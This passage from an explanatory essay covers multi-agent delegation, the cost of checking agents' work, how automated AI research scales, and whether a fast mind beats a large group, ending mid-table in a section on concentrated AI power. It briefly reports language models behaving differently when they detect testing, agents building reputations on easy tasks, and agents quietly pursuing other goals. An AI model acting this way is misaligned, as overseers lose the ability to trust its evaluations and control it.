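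Another rule in the framework is that a delegator should keep dividing a task until someone can check each piece precisely, for example with an automated test. This would help with software, but checking each piece doesn't show that the delegator chose the right pieces. Every answer about the town's streetlights would have passed a precise check, and the town still would have lost money. The framework is also untested as a whole. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, builds on the framework and notes that the framework leaves the implementation open.

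Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, tackle a narrower question that they could test, which is when an orchestrator should use several workers at all. Their system divides a job into subtasks and groups them into layers, so that no subtask needs results from others in its layer. For each layer, the orchestrator estimates how many tokens each subtask will take (t₁, t₂ and so on) and compares

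serial cost = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

parallel cost = max(t₁, …, tₙ) + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the work new workers do to learn what the orchestrator already knows, and alignment is the work of making their results consistent. Suppose each chapter of a manual takes 3,000 tokens, re-exploration 1,500 and alignment 2,500. Several workers writing one chapter each then take as long as it takes to generate 7,000 tokens. One agent would need 12,000 tokens to write four chapters, so several workers finish sooner. But one agent needs only 6,000 tokens for two chapters, so it finishes those sooner alone. This comparison measures time rather than expense, because it counts only the longest subtask even though the user pays for all of them.

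SquidAgent also reduces both kinds of overhead. Each worker starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, before the workers begin. Because its cost estimates are uncertain, SquidAgent uses several workers only if the estimated serial cost is more than 1.9 times the estimated parallel cost.

The estimates are in tokens because language models are poor at predicting how long they will take. For 59 subtasks, predicted and actual token counts had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for predicted and actual time.

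SquidAgent finished nine programming and writing tasks 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code without an orchestrator, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model judged that SquidAgent also met slightly more of the quality criteria (98.2% against 97.1%). In a test on four of the tasks, running every layer in parallel cut output from 42.9 to 29.1 words per second. Much of the benefit therefore came from using several workers selectively.

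One of the tasks also shows how fragile the rule is. SquidAgent wrote the six chapters of a mathematics reference in parallel, followed by four appendices full of cross-references. It estimated that parallel work on the appendices would be almost twice as fast, but the whole job went faster when one agent wrote them. The 1.9 threshold is just high enough to make the rule choose one agent here, but Lin and colleagues chose that threshold using this task, which is one of the nine in their main results. The rule also doesn't count time spent waiting for tools, and it doesn't allow part of a layer to run in parallel and the rest in sequence.

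### When checking costs less than doing

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a solution by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. With the newspaper's routes, the difficulty of checking depends on what the worker claims. If the worker claims that a schedule saves at least 4, the company only has to add up the savings for each city. But to check a claim that no schedule saves more than 4, the company may have to search through the alternatives itself.

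For some tasks, checking the result takes a lot of work. In the worst case, just writing down the two robots' full plan takes exponential time, and the obvious way to check it is to go through every sequence of observations they might make. Tomašev and colleagues place computer programs and mathematical proofs among the easiest results to check and open-ended research among the hardest. If an agent reports that no study has found a certain side effect, a checker may have to repeat the whole search to be sure.

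Human checking can limit how much work a group of agents gets done. Suppose an agent takes ten hours to write a report and an expert takes one hour to check it. One expert can keep up with ten agents. If a new model writes the report in 30 minutes, the expert can't keep up with even one agent, and adding more agents only adds to the pile of unchecked reports. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that human experts can become a bottleneck, because following long chains of reasoning and switching between tasks is tiring, and tired people miss errors.

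The expert doesn't have to check everything. A check is a computation like any other, so its value depends on how likely it is to change what happens next. Suppose 5% of reports contain an error that would cost $2,000, and a check finds 80% of these errors. Each check then saves $80 on average and is worth doing if it costs $50. If agents improve and only 2% of reports contain such an error, a check saves $32 on average and is no longer worth $50. But the company knows the error rate only from checking reports, so it has to keep checking some at random, even when no single check seems worth the money.

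A worker's good track record can reduce the need for checks, but Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They also cite experiments in which language models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, so a good record in tests is not enough reason to stop checking real work.

Companies can have AI agents check each other's work, but a checker can miss errors too. A second checker can catch some of these, though it adds little if both are copies of the same model and miss the same kinds of errors.

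When many people or agents divide the checking, they can miss problems that span several parts, or do more work in total. If twelve people each check one chapter of a book, none of them will notice that chapter 3 contradicts chapter 9. Sixty-six people could find such contradictions by each comparing one pair of chapters. They would finish in the time it takes to read two chapters, but they would read 132 chapters in total. A single editor would take six times as long but read only twelve. She could also notice a problem that appears only when three chapters are read together.

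## Does research speed up with the number of researchers?

Research usually speeds up when more people work on it, but less than in proportion to their number, and nobody knows how much less. This matters a great deal for AI companies, which may soon be able to run millions of automated researchers where a few thousand people work now.

### Why a second copy of a discovery is worth little

A laboratory can't double its output by doing the same research twice, the way a bakery can by doubling its bakers, ovens and flour. If two teams find the same way to train a model 5% faster, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, concludes that extra researchers help only to the extent that researchers can split their work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine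 the results.

Suppose a field has 100 improvements within reach, all equally easy to find, and each researcher finds one per year without knowing what the others are doing. Ten researchers find about 9.6 different improvements in a year, 100 find about 63, and 1,000 find practically all 100. A hundred times as many researchers therefore make only about ten times as much progress. With perfect coordination, 100 researchers would find all 100 improvements, but another 900 would have nothing to do until those discoveries brought new ones within reach.

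### The exponent on research effort

Many growth models use a formula from the economist Charles Jones (1995), which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more effort at a given time, and β measures how much harder it gets to sustain the same percentage growth as technology advances. Economists usually put λ below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the speed of progress, and 1,000 times as many make it about 32 times as fast.

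A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is conceivable in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. If models became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

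The exponent is poorly known because historical data mostly reveal the ratio λ/β. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, that ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90% intervals together span 0.38 to 3.2. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01.

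With an exponent of 1.40, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any work. Computing power grew along with research effort in those years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted paper authors, while Bloom and others (2020), according to the OECD, divided research spending by scientists' wages.

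An exponent of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 has the same ratio as the average estimates, so it fits past steady growth equally well. But it implies that 1,000 times as many researchers would make research 32 times faster, not 16,000 times. Other growth models assume that extra researchers don't speed up any single technology. In the models that *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes, a larger population develops more kinds of goods, and the research effort on each stays the same.

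### A ceiling on useful effort

In Jones's formula, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore proposes that

effective effort = the smaller of raw effort and the parallelization ceiling

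The parallelization ceiling is the largest amount of research effort that an organization can use productively at once with its current tools. Trammell doesn't say how high it is. Suppose a company's research effort grows 1,000-fold, but it can absorb only a 50-fold increase:

| Exponent λ | Speedup if all the effort is useful | Speedup with a 50-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 7.1 |
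| 0.75 | 178 | 19 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 |

The ceiling costs the company less when the exponent is low, because the extra researchers would have added little anyway.

Better tools can raise the ceiling. With an accurate simulator of the production line, the factory's engineers could test many changes at the same time, and software for coordinating agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens after automation:

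- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard model's prediction holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than steady growth requires, progress still accelerates, though more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it climb indefinitely.

Suppose every doubling of software quality doubles the number of automated researchers. As a rough guide, the average estimates of λ and β above imply that growth holds steady if each doubling also raises the ceiling by about 65%. Progress accelerates if the ceiling rises more than that and slows down if it rises less. The rise needed for steady growth is 78% if λ/β is 1.2 and 44% if it is 1.9. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

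He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. One is that experiments have serial depth. Companies can run more experiments in parallel, but each training run has to go through its updates in order. They can't avoid this by testing every possible combination of parameter values at once, since a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion combinations. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If a project needs ten such runs, each designed using the results of the previous one, it takes at least two and a half years, however many researchers work on it. Developers can sometimes improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

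The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers need plans that don't overlap and have to learn from each other's results. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AI systems than for people. New copies start with the same knowledge, can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a lot, but he expects this jump to happen only once.

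Copies of a model share biases that lead them to make the same mistakes and make them more likely to pursue the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers these biases a severe limitation today but expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones.

The argument gives strong reason to think that, with any fixed set of tools, there is some limit to how fast research can go. It doesn't show that the limit is low enough to matter soon. Trammell himself thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of using them at once, so history is little help in estimating the limit.

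### What larger human teams achieve

Frederick Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and experienced staff have to stop work to teach them. Communication also grows faster than the team, since ten people form 45 pairs and 15 form 105.

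Suppose ten programmers have 20 person-months of work left, so they need two more months. Five newcomers join. For the first two months they produce nothing while they learn, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team completes 7.5 person-months of work per month during that period and 15 afterward, so it finishes in 2.3 months instead of two. But if 100 person-months of work are left, the same five newcomers cut the remaining time from 10 months to 7.7.

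Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated software projects in a 1991 book and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. The law also has little bearing on a team that is large from the start. AI agents may need very little time to learn a project if a new copy can begin with the full context of an old one.

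Larger teams can have an advantage when a task is complex. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq and others (2021) had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and some pairs could not live together or next door to each other. The researchers made the puzzle harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Everyone first worked alone, and then the researchers randomly assigned them to solve similar puzzles either alone or in groups of three.

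On complex puzzles, a group was as fast as the fastest of an equal number of people working separately, and it scored more points per unit of time than the most efficient of them. Groups had no such advantage on simple puzzles. Groups tried more solutions, and more varied ones, but the best individuals found better solutions.

This is evidence against the idea that one person always does better when the parts of a task depend on each other. However, a group of three that is only as fast as its fastest member working alone uses three times the labor to finish in the same time. The study also used small groups and a puzzle that takes minutes, so we can't infer from it what happens when a laboratory grows from 1,000 people to a million.

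### Counting agents on the same problem

Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measure their progress over a fixed period. One candidate is training NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, which programmers already compete to do. Fixing the period helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of a long project. His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work separately could have been developed at the same time, while those that depend strongly on each other probably had to be developed one after another.

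*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) comes close to this test, with teams of up to 100 agents working for 12 hours. Its title is its conclusion, and test-time compute means the computation a model uses while working on a task. The study covers more than 8,000 agent runs, but the largest teams worked on only four tasks, usually with two runs per task, which is too few to locate a ceiling. Cost is an obstacle, since a team of 100 needed 140 high-end GPUs at once for one of the tasks.

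*Agensh* (2026) gave teams of different sizes six hours to reproduce existing software, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the average results for five tasks:

| Agents | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

With 128 times as many agents, the share of tests passed rose by 49%. If progress is proportional to that share, it grew as the number of agents raised to the power of about 0.08. But the remaining tests may be harder than the ones already passed, and a larger team reaches the hard ones sooner. So even comparing teams over the same fixed period doesn't fully separate the effect of poor coordination from that of growing difficulty. Larger teams also reached the same scores earlier, which the final scores don't show.

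For agents that do machine-learning research, *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time, so each added agent helps less than the one before. The researchers chose a formula with this property in advance, so a good fit is only weak evidence of diminishing returns. They also assumed that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, however short the time, which rules out Trammell's ceiling.

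Agents can benefit from exploring different directions. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared three teams of agents with a single agent on five-minute training runs of a small GPT model. The teams, which worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer, reached a given score after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. Starting from an already strong program, the single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The teams reported seven, although one was only a recalibration of the starting score. The comparison counts experiments, not tokens, so the teams may have used more tokens per experiment.

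Coordination tools also matter, as expected if they raise the ceiling. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote GPU programs that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those of agents exploring independently. The reduction was 1.3% to 33.9% compared with agents that shared experience but had no specialized roles. Because the second range has a higher maximum, sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one case. This may be because agents that read the same results start to pursue the same ideas.

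More agents don't always produce better ideas, though. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one, three, five or seven agents to look for open research questions. The average quality was highest with three agents, and the best question was about equally good with any of these numbers. In robotics, however, *ENPIRE* (2026) found that adding agents, each with its own robot, greatly shortened the search for a good control program. Each new agent therefore added experiments as well as ideas.

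METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on NanoGPT itself, but varied the money spent rather than the number of agents (METR, 2026). It estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labor. The agents beat that only on small budgets, with an upper limit that ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

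Even if an agent can do better than a person for $1,000, running it twice won't necessarily double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain types of improvement, so a second run would mostly find ones the first had already made. These runs were preliminary, and newer models may find a wider range.

### Would automated AI research compound?

Better AI systems can do more research, which leads to still better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on this index.

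They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, that gain raises effort by about 1%. They assume that 1% more effort makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At 15% per point, the loop therefore barely sustains itself. If each point raises effort by more than that, progress accelerates.

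Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points, and a 9% increase per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing, so an average over all 16 points may understate the current effect.

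The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold per year, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold would be 18%. If it grew tenfold per year, as another suggests, the threshold would be 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. This calculation can't settle the question until companies publish better data.

People who expect research to accelerate can point to how quickly it is being automated. According to Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They calculate that after full automation the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out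 any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

Skeptics can point to inputs that don't grow with the number of automated researchers, such as the chips needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. Some improvements to algorithms also work well only in large models, so better ideas may have to wait for more computing power. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to make rapid growth eventually level off in an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when.

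Tasks that only people can do would set another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that a human staff of L could do with unlimited computing power:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, research capacity can't exceed 100 times that of the human staff. If no task can substitute for another, σ is 0 and the limit is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law when 10% of a computation is serial. More efficient models add researchers without raising these limits, but if more capable models can do 99% of tasks, the limits rise to 10,000 and 100 times.

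The forecast of a tenfold pace within a year and a half also depends on λ and on the absence of a parallelization ceiling. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, the same method gives about 3.7 years. If λ and β keep their original values but a ceiling limits progress from the start and rises by 80% with each doubling of software quality, reaching a tenfold pace takes about three years. If the ceiling rises by only 65% per doubling, the pace never increases. Chan and colleagues cite the warning in Trammell's paper that such models may not hold for very large amounts of research labor.

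## Can a large group match a single faster mind?

A researcher who thinks faster can speed up work that adding more researchers cannot. Suppose ten studies each take a year of thought that can't be divided among people, and each study builds on the one before. A hundred people who think at ordinary speed still need ten years, but one person who thinks ten times as fast needs only one year. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that, in AI research, extra copies of an agent don't help to produce new insights, whereas an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. But this claim is based on a model that assumes insights must be worked out one step at a time, not on measurements. In tests, teams of agents that explored different directions have found improvements that a single agent missed.

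### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that an intelligence far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, in the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

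Each form suits different tasks. Bostrom calls the tasks a system can do by itself its direct reach, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to his chapter. He thinks all the forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. For example, a large enough group of engineers might build a fast mind, but not in time for someone who needs an answer this year.

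### How one fast processor imitates many slow ones

A single processor can keep up with a group of P processors on any computation if it is P times as fast as each of them. It carries out one step for the first member of the group, then one for the second, and so on. In the time each member takes to finish one step, the single processor finishes a step for all of them.

The group can't imitate the fast processor in the same way, because only one member can work at a time on a chain of dependent steps. The group therefore takes P times as long to finish the chain.

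The earlier limits on parallel running time show how far the group can fall behind. Let W be the work and D the serial depth, both measured in the time a slow processor needs. If messages cost nothing, then

time for the fast processor = W/P

max(W/P, D) ≤ time for the group ≤ W/P + D

So the group never finishes before the fast processor, and it takes at most 1 + P × D/W times as long. Suppose a project has a million hours of work and the group has 100 members. The fast processor needs 10,000 hours. If the longest chain takes 100 hours, the group needs at most 10,100 hours, or 1% longer. If the longest chain takes 100,000 hours, the group needs at least ten times as long as the fast processor.

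*Superintelligence 5* reaches the same conclusion informally and considers a possible exception. A group whose members have different knowledge and approaches may think of things that one person wouldn't. According to the guide, a single fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. It would have to learn what the others know, but it would have time, since a four-year degree takes about 15 days at 100 times normal speed.

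### What the comparison leaves out

To imitate 1,000 workers, the fast processor also needs their memories. If each worker has quick access to 100 gigabytes of data, the fast processor needs equally quick access to 100 terabytes. It may then spend most of its time fetching data as it switches from one worker to the next. If the workers exchange messages only once an hour, it can do an hour's work for each before switching, but it has to switch constantly if they communicate all the time, as neurons do.

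Engineers also don't know how to build a processor 1,000 times as fast as today's. The fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at just under 2 gigahertz but has nearly 17,000 arithmetic units. A company that buys more computing power therefore mostly gets more processors rather than faster ones.

Bostrom estimates that digital components could be ten million times as fast as neurons. But a language model performs a huge number of operations for every word, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second is only about 15 times as fast as a person talking.

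Forecasts about AI sometimes hide this difference by combining speed with the number of copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AIs could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a field of mathematics that is only five years old. If 200,000 copies worked at human speed for those five years, their total would be a million years, but no copy would have studied for more than five. The paper also suggests that AIs could spend thousands of consecutive human lifetimes on one problem. Extra copies don't help with that. To fit a thousand lifetimes of 80 years into a decade, a single system would have to think 8,000 times as fast as a person.

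### Are firms already superintelligent?

Some people argue that we already live with superintelligences, because firms and governments can do far more than any individual. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* points out that organizations pursue goals, buy computers and pay for AI research, so they can also improve their own thinking. On this view, a powerful AI would not be a new kind of thing. *The UFAI among us* describes corporations as AIs that use people as components. It considers them badly designed because they pass information down the hierarchy well but up it poorly. If 50 branch managers each hear two complaints about the same part, headquarters may never learn that there were 100 complaints.

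Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the research institute MIRI, objected that a superintelligence has to be at least as good as people at nearly every skill, from proving theorems to composing music. An oil company is better than any person at drilling wells but not at writing novels. The essay on organizations replies that only the skills that serve an organization's own goals should count. This part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence", so no experiment could settle it.

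Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* suggests that the answer depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves. The article suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, since firms often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would. A firm also can't react faster than its employees, because adding people doesn't make anyone think faster.

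Robert Miles makes a similar point about the computer game StarCraft in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Several fairly good players who control one army together will still lose to a single very good player.

The best-known example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never worked so hard on a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, discusses the game in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

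Combining ideas helped the team play far better than its best members could have played alone, but 5,000 people still lost to one. Yudkowsky explains that a player who had analyzed a position could not copy her understanding into a hundred other heads, have each explore a different variation, and then merge what they found. She had to explain it in words, and each listener had to work out what she meant.

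However, the game is weak evidence. Most voters were not strong players, so they added little. Yudkowsky also notes in a later correction that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, while the team could not see his thoughts.

### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky argues that centuries of progress depend mostly on events happening one after another, which he calls serial causal depth. Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed somebody else to discover electricity first. He points out that Intel could have afforded many more researchers but didn't hire twice as many to develop chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones.

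He compares the longest chains in very different systems:

| Chain | Steps in a row |
|---|---|
| Generations of our ancestors since the Cambrian explosion | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ |
| Statements in a nonstop conversation that began 150,000 years ago | 10¹² |
| Operations of one processor in a day, as of 2013 | 10¹⁴ |

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the steps differ in size. A single computer operation might multiply two numbers, while a single statement in a conversation can sum up a week's thought. The table therefore shows that computers can run very long chains of steps, but not that a computer does more thinking in a day than humanity has done in its history.

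Groups can also build long chains of ideas. Scientists write down their results and others continue from there, so a civilization can reach ideas that depend on thousands of earlier ones. But the chain grows only as fast as people think, write and read. A faster mind would need fewer years to build the same chain.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect faster chips to matter much. He thinks AI will improve mainly through better algorithms, partly because the first advanced systems will probably use far more steps per thought than necessary, and cutting those steps would make them faster on the same hardware.

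### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about where capability comes from, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to *Why AI may not foom*, Hanson expects that few deep insights about intelligence are left to discover. He thinks that progress in AI comes from getting many details right, and that new techniques usually spread between firms through conferences and staff who change jobs. On this view, capability lies mostly in a huge number of small, specialized tools and skills that people share across the economy. A single mind, however fast, would have to acquire most of them before it could compete with everyone else.

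*Why AI may not foom* applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to improvements that speed up only part of a task. If a programmer spends 5% of her time finding her way around the code, even a tool that eliminated that work would make her only about 5% faster.

Genewein and colleagues' report on how AI might develop beyond human level provides some support for Hanson. It attributes the growing efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But small changes can depend on each other. If each of a thousand small improvements works only after the previous one is in place, they form a long chain, and a faster mind still has the advantage.

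Yudkowsky's main reply is that civilization uses its brains very inefficiently. Everyone spends years in school, few people become scientists, and scientists lose time to sleep and paperwork. He also points to the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than other scientists with a brain of roughly ordinary size. This suggests that differences between individual minds matter a great deal, though von Neumann also relied on centuries of other people's mathematics.

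Hanson likes to ask why people can't already do what an AI supposedly could, and Yudkowsky considers this a wise question. Suppose an AI could spend nearly all its computing power on research. People can't do that because they have to earn a living, which raises the question of why the AI wouldn't have to. Yudkowsky answers that it could earn enough with a small part of its computing power. Hanson would then ask why other AIs don't compete for the same jobs and push down the pay. The answer depends on whether one AI is far ahead of the rest, which was their original disagreement.

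### Redundancy and distance

In the comments on *Why AI may not foom*, one reader compares a smart person who has 100 days to solve a problem with 100 smart people who have one day. The reader expects the one person to do better on most problems, and probably even to beat 1,000 people. This is a guess, though it fits the results of Ought's programming relay.

Another reader explains that group members who work independently repeat each other's work, while those who specialize have to exchange messages over much greater distances than the parts of one brain do. Enlarging a single mind avoids some of this duplication and delay, though distance eventually slows it down too.

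More minds or faster minds can't substitute for better ones. A third reader points out that neither 10,000 chickens nor one chicken that thinks 10,000 times as fast would amount to a superhuman intelligence.

### Why copies of one model are different

Copies of an AI model avoid much of what makes human groups inefficient. Genewein and colleagues note that developers can copy a model and everything it has in memory, and can start or stop copies as needed. Copies can also learn from each other's experience by averaging their updates, as in data parallelism, although watching another system act doesn't always teach a system to act.

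An AI agent can therefore share its full analysis with other copies of itself, which Kasparov's opponents couldn't do with each other, but merging the copies' results is still difficult. Suppose an agent has filled its context with 100,000 tokens of analysis. A developer can give that whole context to 100 new copies, and each can explore a different move. If each copy writes 50,000 tokens, the total is 5 million, more than most models can read at once. If each copy sends back a 500-token summary instead, a single agent can read them all, but the summaries leave out 99% of what the copies wrote.

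Genewein and colleagues suggest that human-level AIs might form fully automated companies that solve problems no single member could, or might trade with each other in markets. People need deep hierarchies partly because they communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. That might remove layers of management, but somebody would still have to make sense of the answers. If copies of the executive held ten-minute conversations with 100,000 employees, the transcripts would total about 150 million words.

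Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of identical models can benefit from differences in skill. In today's AI teams, the specialists are often the same model with different instructions, so the gains often come from parallel work alone. The earlier experiments with different assignments and with mixed models don't settle the question.

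Developers could also train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it thousands of times. That would fit Hanson's picture of many specialized skills, except that anyone with the model could have all those skills at once.

### Which tasks favor which side

| What the task requires | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate pieces that are easy to check | Translating a large program file by file | A large group |
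| Work in many places at once | Selling coffee in thousands of shops | A large group |
| Many specialties that fit together in known ways | Designing an airliner | A large group, or a fast mind with time to learn them all |
| A long chain of dependent steps | Squaring a number and taking the remainder, a million times | A faster mind |
| Many facts that bear on every decision | Playing Go | A smarter mind |
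| Results from slow or scarce equipment | Observing distant galaxies | More equipment |

Yudkowsky argues that thinking faster helps less when researchers have to wait for equipment. If all astronomers suddenly thought twice as fast, they would still have to wait for telescopes. He suspects that most research isn't limited in this way, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main constraint, laboratories would run it around the clock.

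*Superintelligence 5* estimates that a person who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately are only a bit faster than one. The group's gain depends on how much search times vary. If every search takes 8 to 12 minutes, ten people still need at least 8 minutes. If some searches take seconds and others take hours, one of the ten will probably find the answer quickly.

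A field can also favor a group even when each problem in it favors a faster mind. Yudkowsky gives pure mathematics as his example of a field limited only by how fast people think. A proof can require a long chain of reasoning, but different mathematicians can work on different proofs. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in 2026.

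### One mind or many?

Some of the disagreement comes from how people count minds. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. They set a very high bar so that they don't have to separate individuals from groups. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. No ordinary firm meets that standard. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom also reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. People may therefore agree about everything Boeing can do but disagree about whether to call it superintelligent.

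The line between quality and speed is also partly a matter of definition. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't understand linear algebra but has unlimited time and paper. By following simple rules, this person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and get correct answers about linear algebra without understanding them. One could say that the person is merely very slow, or that the understanding belongs to the simulation. The choice makes no practical difference because the simulation would be too slow to use. If von Neumann's brain performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, a figure Yudkowsky uses for the human brain, and the person performed one per second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought would take more than 300 million years.

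## Is concentrated computing power more dangerous than distributed cognition?

For safety, whether a million copies of a model act together matters much more than whether they count as one mind or many, which is partly a question of definition. People who worry about AI taking power often imagine one system with one goal, and some think many separate systems would keep each other in check. Others think many systems could be just as dangerous, or even more so because nobody would be in charge of them. The two sides often mean different things by "concentration".

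### What can be concentrated

The AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to ask where powerful AI will emerge on a spectrum from one organization in one country to many organizations and countries. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "concentrated" can describe who develops the models, who offers them as a service, or who decides what they do. One company might develop the best model and license it to hundreds of others, which run it for millions of customers. According to the post, there are clear signs that development is becoming concentrated and somewhat weaker signs that services are, but control is still spread over many users.

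Hardware and goals can also be concentrated or distributed. A company can run its models in one data center or in fifty. A person who is officially in control of an agent may not notice that it is pursuing a different goal.

| Situation | Hardware | Development | Control over use | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
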